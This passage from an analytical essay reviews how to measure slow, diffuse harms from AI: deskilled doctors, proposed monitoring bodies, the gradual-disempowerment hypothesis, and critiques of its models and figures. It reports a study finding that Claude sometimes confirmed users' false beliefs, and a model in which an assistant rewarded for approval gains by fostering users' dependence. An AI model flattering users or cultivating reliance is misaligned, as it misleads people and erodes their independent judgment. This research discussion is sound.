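After the software arrived, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it. This makes it less likely that doctors kept the software for difficult patients and examined only the easy ones without it. But the centres also became busier, performing 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill.

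Most importantly, the Polish data lack a comparison group of doctors who worked through the same months without ever using the software. A randomized trial could supply one by giving the software to some centres and not others, then testing all the doctors without it on similar patients. Testing them again some months after the software is removed would show whether lost skill returns. Until such a trial confirms the result, the Polish figures justify monitoring doctors' unassisted performance, but they are a weak basis for estimating how much skill doctors lose.

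### Who would do the measuring

Few people have both the data and a reason to do such studies. Smuha proposes three remedies, borrowed from environmental law, that could help.

A mandatory public impact assessment would require a public authority to publish an AI system's likely effects on rights, democracy and the rule of law before buying it, and anyone could comment. This would be a natural time to record a baseline, which is easy before adoption and often impossible afterwards. Independent auditors could examine the system after deployment. But an assessment of one project could easily miss harm that builds up across hundreds of them. Smuha similarly criticizes the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act for treating each system's risk in isolation.

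An independent monitoring body is better suited to measuring cumulative harm. Smuha's model for such a body is the European Environment Agency, which collects and publishes information on the state of the environment. A similar agency for AI could run the same surveys for decades and combine data from many companies. A single hospital or employer has little reason to do either.

Smuha concedes that abstract interests such as the rule of law are harder to measure than oil spills or air pollution. She proposes breaking them into more concrete elements, as the World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index does. For AI in welfare offices, these might include how often officials overrule the system and how many decisions courts reverse. Measuring these elements wouldn't by itself show whether AI caused any change. A national index gives one score per country, and the EU has only 27 countries, all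 adopting AI while much else changes. Comparing individual offices that adopt a system at different times would be more informative.

The third remedy is a set of rights that people could use without proving that AI had harmed them personally. Anyone could request information about AI systems that public authorities use, comment on plans to introduce them, and challenge a decision that an authority made without a proper assessment. This would help with the threshold problem, since a researcher or charity could act on behalf of people who had each lost very little. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, partly provides this by letting anyone complain to a regulator about a suspected breach, but a complaint does not help when the harmful practice is lawful.

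These rights would be easier to apply to public authorities than to private companies, which hold much of the data on how people use AI. Smuha suggests exploring whether to extend them to private systems that have a large effect on society, while protecting legitimate business secrets. For a study of loneliness or lost skill, this extension would probably matter more than the original right. The monitoring body seems the most useful of the three remedies, provided it has the power to obtain company data. Smuha does not claim that the environmental mechanisms are infallible or that the analogy always holds.

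### Acting early or waiting

Even a well-run monitoring body would have to decide how much evidence is enough. Investigators usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no harm, but a 20% risk of missing a harm of the expected size. That may be the wrong balance for a harm that is hard to reverse. If they also accepted a 20% risk of a false alarm, the loneliness study would need about 33,000 people per group instead of 58,000, and might produce a warning sooner.

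False alarms also do harm. If a clinic blames its detection software for a drop in doctors' performance that was caused by overwork, and switches the software off, doctors may miss adenomas it would have found. If high interest rates or disrupted schooling caused the shortage of jobs for young people, restricting AI would sacrifice its benefits without bringing the jobs back.

Waiting for better evidence has other drawbacks. More young people may miss the entry-level jobs in which they would have gained experience, and more doctors may train without learning to work unaided. The harm may also become more expensive to correct while the evidence improves, as in Collingridge's dilemma.

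A rough calculation can help in deciding whether to impose early limits on AI assistants. Suppose the limits would prevent all 500,000 extra cases of loneliness if the harm is real, but either way would deprive users of benefits worth as much as preventing 100,000 cases. The limits are then worth imposing if the probability that the harm is real is above 20%, which is well short of proof. If the lost benefits were worth as much as preventing 400,000 cases, the probability would have to exceed 80%.

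Less burdensome measures need less evidence to justify them, and some also improve the evidence. A clinic could have its doctors work without the software on one randomly chosen day a week. This might help them keep their skills, and it would give the clinic a continuing record of how well they perform unaided, but some patients would go without the software's help on those days. Waiting is easiest to defend when somebody is collecting the data that would settle the question, because otherwise a clinic may wait five years and learn nothing.

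## Judging whether small losses add up to gradual disempowerment

Fading skills, loneliness and missed first jobs are separate harms, and an investigator could measure each without asking where they lead together. Together they might lead to gradual disempowerment, in which people permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and states through many small steps, without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the case for this hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

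### The argument step by step

Kulveit and colleagues claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, but that nothing guarantees this. People keep these systems serving them partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting, and partly because the systems can't run without them. A government funded by taxes needs citizens healthy and educated enough to earn money, and a dictator needs soldiers who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate acts, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

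AI would weaken both kinds of influence if it replaced human labour and thought. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into other work, but AI might be able to do that work too. People would then lose their wages, and with them much of their power as consumers. A strike would no longer stop production, and a police force of machines would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Where a system already rewards something harmful, such as addictive content, AI could pursue the reward more effectively than people do.

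Losses in one system would then cause losses in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use some of the profit to lobby against rules that protect workers. A remedy for one loss could also cause another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, nobody would need to go hungry, but citizens would depend on payments from a government that no longer depended on their work.

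The final claim is that the loss could be irreversible. Past regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they depended on human labour. A state and an economy that didn't depend on it would not face that limit, and people might have no way left to force a change. In the worst case, they would be unable to get enough land, energy or food to survive.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that are funded by oil revenue instead of taxes, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it still taxes its citizens heavily. A state that depends less on its citizens may find it easier to ignore them, but it won't necessarily do so. The later claims have no close precedent, and they hold only if AI replaces people in most important roles instead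 of just assisting them.

### How growth could hide the loss

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a milder outcome in which people stay well off but lose their share of influence. Consumer spending is about 70% of the US economy. As an invented example, suppose an economy grows from 100 to 400 units while household spending rises from 70 to 120. Households can buy 71% more, but their share of spending has fallen from 70% to 30%. Most production now serves other buyers, such as AI-run firms ordering computing equipment from each other.

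In politics, crime might fall and public services improve while elected politicians rely on AI systems to choose policies, draft laws and explain what they mean. Elections would continue but have less effect on how the country is governed. For culture, Kulveit and colleagues compare the situation to that of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but whose cultures have little influence on the states they live in.

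Even if everyone is richer, a smaller share could matter if the goods people need become expensive. People would compete with AI-run firms for land and electricity, and a household that can buy 71% more of most things could still be outbid for those. A smaller share also leaves people less able to change the economy's direction if they come to dislike it. Standard statistics would show little sign of these problems, because output, incomes and crime rates would all look good.

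### How this relates to harms that are hard to recognize

The entry in Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy concerns whether anyone can recognize a harm, while gradual disempowerment is a hypothesis about where many harms lead. Neither implies the other. If doctors who rely on detection software miss more adenomas, patients may die without anyone noticing the cause, but the public can still change how hospitals work. Conversely, everyone might see AI taking over important decisions and object, but competition could still prevent any company or country from holding back alone.

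Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing influence either. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. They would count losing a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values.

The taxonomy cites an earlier paper linking small harms to catastrophe, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one, in which many lesser disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission is minor. One scenario, set in 2040, combines manipulation,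 insecure household devices, mass surveillance and the loss of nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Kasirzadeh chose these assumptions to illustrate the mechanism and leaves open where the critical thresholds lie.

Kasirzadeh's path ends in collapse, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of human influence that could become permanent while the economy keeps growing. An investigator might therefore test Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis by checking whether power grids, banks and elections take longer to recover from each successive disruption, since they could be getting weaker even if they recover every time. Testing for gradual disempowerment would require measuring how much influence people have, even when nothing has broken down.

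### Indicators of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators, four of which appear below. The last column lists problems an investigator would have to solve before relying on each indicator.

| Proposed indicator | What a rise might mean | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital | Production depends less on people | People may still own the AI and choose what it produces |
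| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Managers have handed over control | A manager who approves every AI recommendation may appear in the records as the decision-maker |
| Share of widely consumed content made mainly by AI | People have less say in what spreads | A person may direct AI-made work closely, while human writers may write to please an algorithm |
| Complexity of legislation | Citizens can no longer follow the law | Laws can grow more complex for other reasons, and AI may help people understand them |

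Three of the four measure how much AI is doing, not how much influence people have. Suppose AI writes 80% of a country's news articles. People may have as much influence as before if editors choose the subjects and readers can easily switch to another outlet, but much less if one company's system chooses the subjects. The open research questions listed by Kulveit and colleagues include how to tell when AI is helping people and when it is displacing their influence, and where the tipping points are.

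They also admit that there is no external reference point for measuring how well many of these systems serve people. A hospital can check an AI diagnosis against a biopsy, but researchers judging whether an economy or a culture gives people what they want have to rely on purchases, votes and surveys, all of which the economy and culture influence. If AI-made entertainment changed people's tastes and then satisfied the new ones, a survey would show that people were content, but not whether they had been led away from something they would have valued more.

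A more promising item on the list is how effectively democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. Investigators could have independent reviewers identify which appeals against public agencies' decisions were justified, then compare how often those appeals succeeded before and after the agencies adopted an AI system. A drop in the success rate would be evidence of lost influence. The number of appeals would be a poorer indicator, because it would also fall if the agencies made fewer mistakes.

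### What 1.5 million conversations reveal

The largest direct study so far concerns individuals. Sharma and colleagues used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation could disempower a user.

"Reality distortion" means the conversation could give the user false beliefs, for example when Claude confirms a user's suspicion that intelligence agencies are following them. "Value judgment distortion" means the user hands moral judgments to the AI, for example by asking whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the answer. "Action distortion" means the user hands over decisions that depend on personal values, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it.

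Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. The other two were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development. If people had 100 million chatbot conversations a day and every chatbot behaved like Claude, about 76,000 conversations a day would have severe potential for reality distortion. This is only a guide to the possible scale, because Sharma and colleagues expect rates to differ between providers.

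These figures measure the potential for distortion, because transcripts rarely show what users value or what they do afterwards. Signs of actual distortion were rarer. Users seemed to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. The true rates may be higher, since a user who regrets a message may not return to tell Claude.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, sharply so around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase.

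But the people giving ratings may have changed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 300 are complaints about failed tasks. If a better model eliminates the failures that led to those complaints, the disempowering share rises from 5% to about 7%, even though the number of disempowering conversations stays the same. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The release of new Claude models in May 2025 may have contributed, but the rise was gradual and the data can't isolate a cause.

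Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to the average rated conversation. Approval was also above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where they had acted against their values, partly because the classifiers used signs of regret to identify these cases. A company that relied on complaints would therefore learn about users who regretted a message, but it could miss users who had come to believe in a conspiracy, since they might praise the conversation.

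*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) presents a formal model that suggests how approval and dependence could grow together. In its example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions, finds them reliable and stops checking. A year later, the person can't reconstruct the route alone, though no single answer was bad. In the model, reliance grows when the assistant encourages it and fades when the encouragement stops. An assistant rewarded for approval in each exchange can gain by building up reliance if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, it gains in sessions of 16 exchanges but not 15. The model shows that this incentive can exist, but not how often real assistants act on it.

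Even a much higher rate would not show that humanity was becoming disempowered. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so the 1,140 severe cases could be a diffuse harm to 1,140 people or a concentrated harm to 100 people who each had about 11. They acknowledge that people could lose influence over the economy and culture with or without much distortion of individual beliefs. They suggest one possible connection, which remains a conjecture. If teams of people and AI do work that departs from the people's own values but outcompete everyone else, more of society's important work could come to depart from human values. Two of the study's four authors also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two worked at Anthropic, so an independent group should repeat the analysis on other assistants.

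### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. treat the public as too passive. Their accounts include feedback that makes the losses worse, but leave out feedback that would slow them. When people believe a technology threatens them, they organize. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI during their 2023 labour dispute. The European Union, China and the United States also already regulate AI in incompatible ways, which makes a single worldwide slide into disempowerment less likely. Jedlička expects many branching paths, some with serious conflict.

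This is a good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth. But the criticism is slightly too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that AI could help states predict and suppress protests, and that countries that held back might lose ground to those that did not. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect and that some paths could still end in disempowerment.

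People organize only against losses they notice. Workers notice when they lose their jobs, but they might not notice their share of influence declining while their incomes rise. People can also be wrong about the cause of a loss. Jedlička observes that when a company lays off staff, mobilization depends more on whom the public blames than on whether AI was responsible. Protest is therefore an unreliable measure of harm from AI, because people may not protest a harm they haven't noticed and may blame AI for one it didn't cause.

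The absence of corrective feedback matters even more in Sahoo (2026), *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. Sahoo argues that AI systems built to capture attention would draw governments towards visible crises and away from slow problems. Officials would delegate more decisions to AI, lose the ability to question them, and then delegate still more. The model represents this as:

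$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha U_t)$$

C is the human capacity to contest AI decisions, and D is the share of decisions delegated to AI. U is 1 in a year when people do not use their capacity and 0 otherwise. In the baseline, δ is 8% and α is 9%. If people delegate every decision and never use their capacity, it shrinks by 17% a year, leaving 16% of the original after ten years. With Sahoo's slowest rates, 3% for δ and 2% for α, 60% would be left.

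Sahoo reports that capacity falls below the point of no return after 15 to 20 years in the baseline, 40 to 50 years with the slowest rates and 8 to 12 with the fastest. He treats the crossing in all three cases as a sign of robustness. But the equation has no term for recovery, so capacity can only fall or stay the same, whatever the rates. If institutions rebuilt 10% of their lost capacity each year, capacity would level off at about 37%, even with full delegation and no use. Whether 37% is enough depends on where the point of no return lies, which nobody has measured.

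The rates come from studies of outsourcing, privatization and fading skills, not from governments that had delegated decisions to advanced AI. As a historical check, Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. But the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion would be nearer 5% of the total than 86%. The percentages may be shares of only the categories that Sahoo selected. The decline also began with the 2008 financial crisis, so it is weak evidence about AI. The model is useful for working out what its assumptions imply, but its dates are not forecasts.

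### Whether slow change leaves time to adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University are more optimistic in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their prediction that large economic and social effects will be slow, "on the timescale of decades". In a slide presentation also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes four stages, which are the invention of a method (such as a language model), the development of products that use it (such as an AI code editor), their early adoption, and the wider adaptation that follows. Each stage takes time, so rapid gains in what models can do would not by themselves refute the prediction. If the prediction is right, schools, courts and employers would have years to find problems and adjust.

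One reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Another, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, points out that when machines replaced muscle power, people could still sell their brain power, and asks what they would sell if machines replaced that too. Both replies are about where the change ends up, which can't be inferred from its speed. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require a sudden jump in capabilities, so it is compatible with decades of slow adoption.

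Slow change gives people more opportunities to correct course, but they have to notice that something is wrong. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to the essay, acknowledges that AI companions and delusions linked to flattering chatbots surprised most observers. It also notes that election manipulation by AI, which many people had expected soon, had not happened. Forecasts have missed some harms and overstated others, which strengthens the case for measuring effects as they appear.

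Slow adoption would make that easier because comparison groups would last longer. A baseline for gradual disempowerment would have to include records of human influence, such as how often justified appeals succeed or how closely public spending follows changes in what voters want. Agencies that have not yet delegated decisions about appeals and spending to AI can still collect these records.
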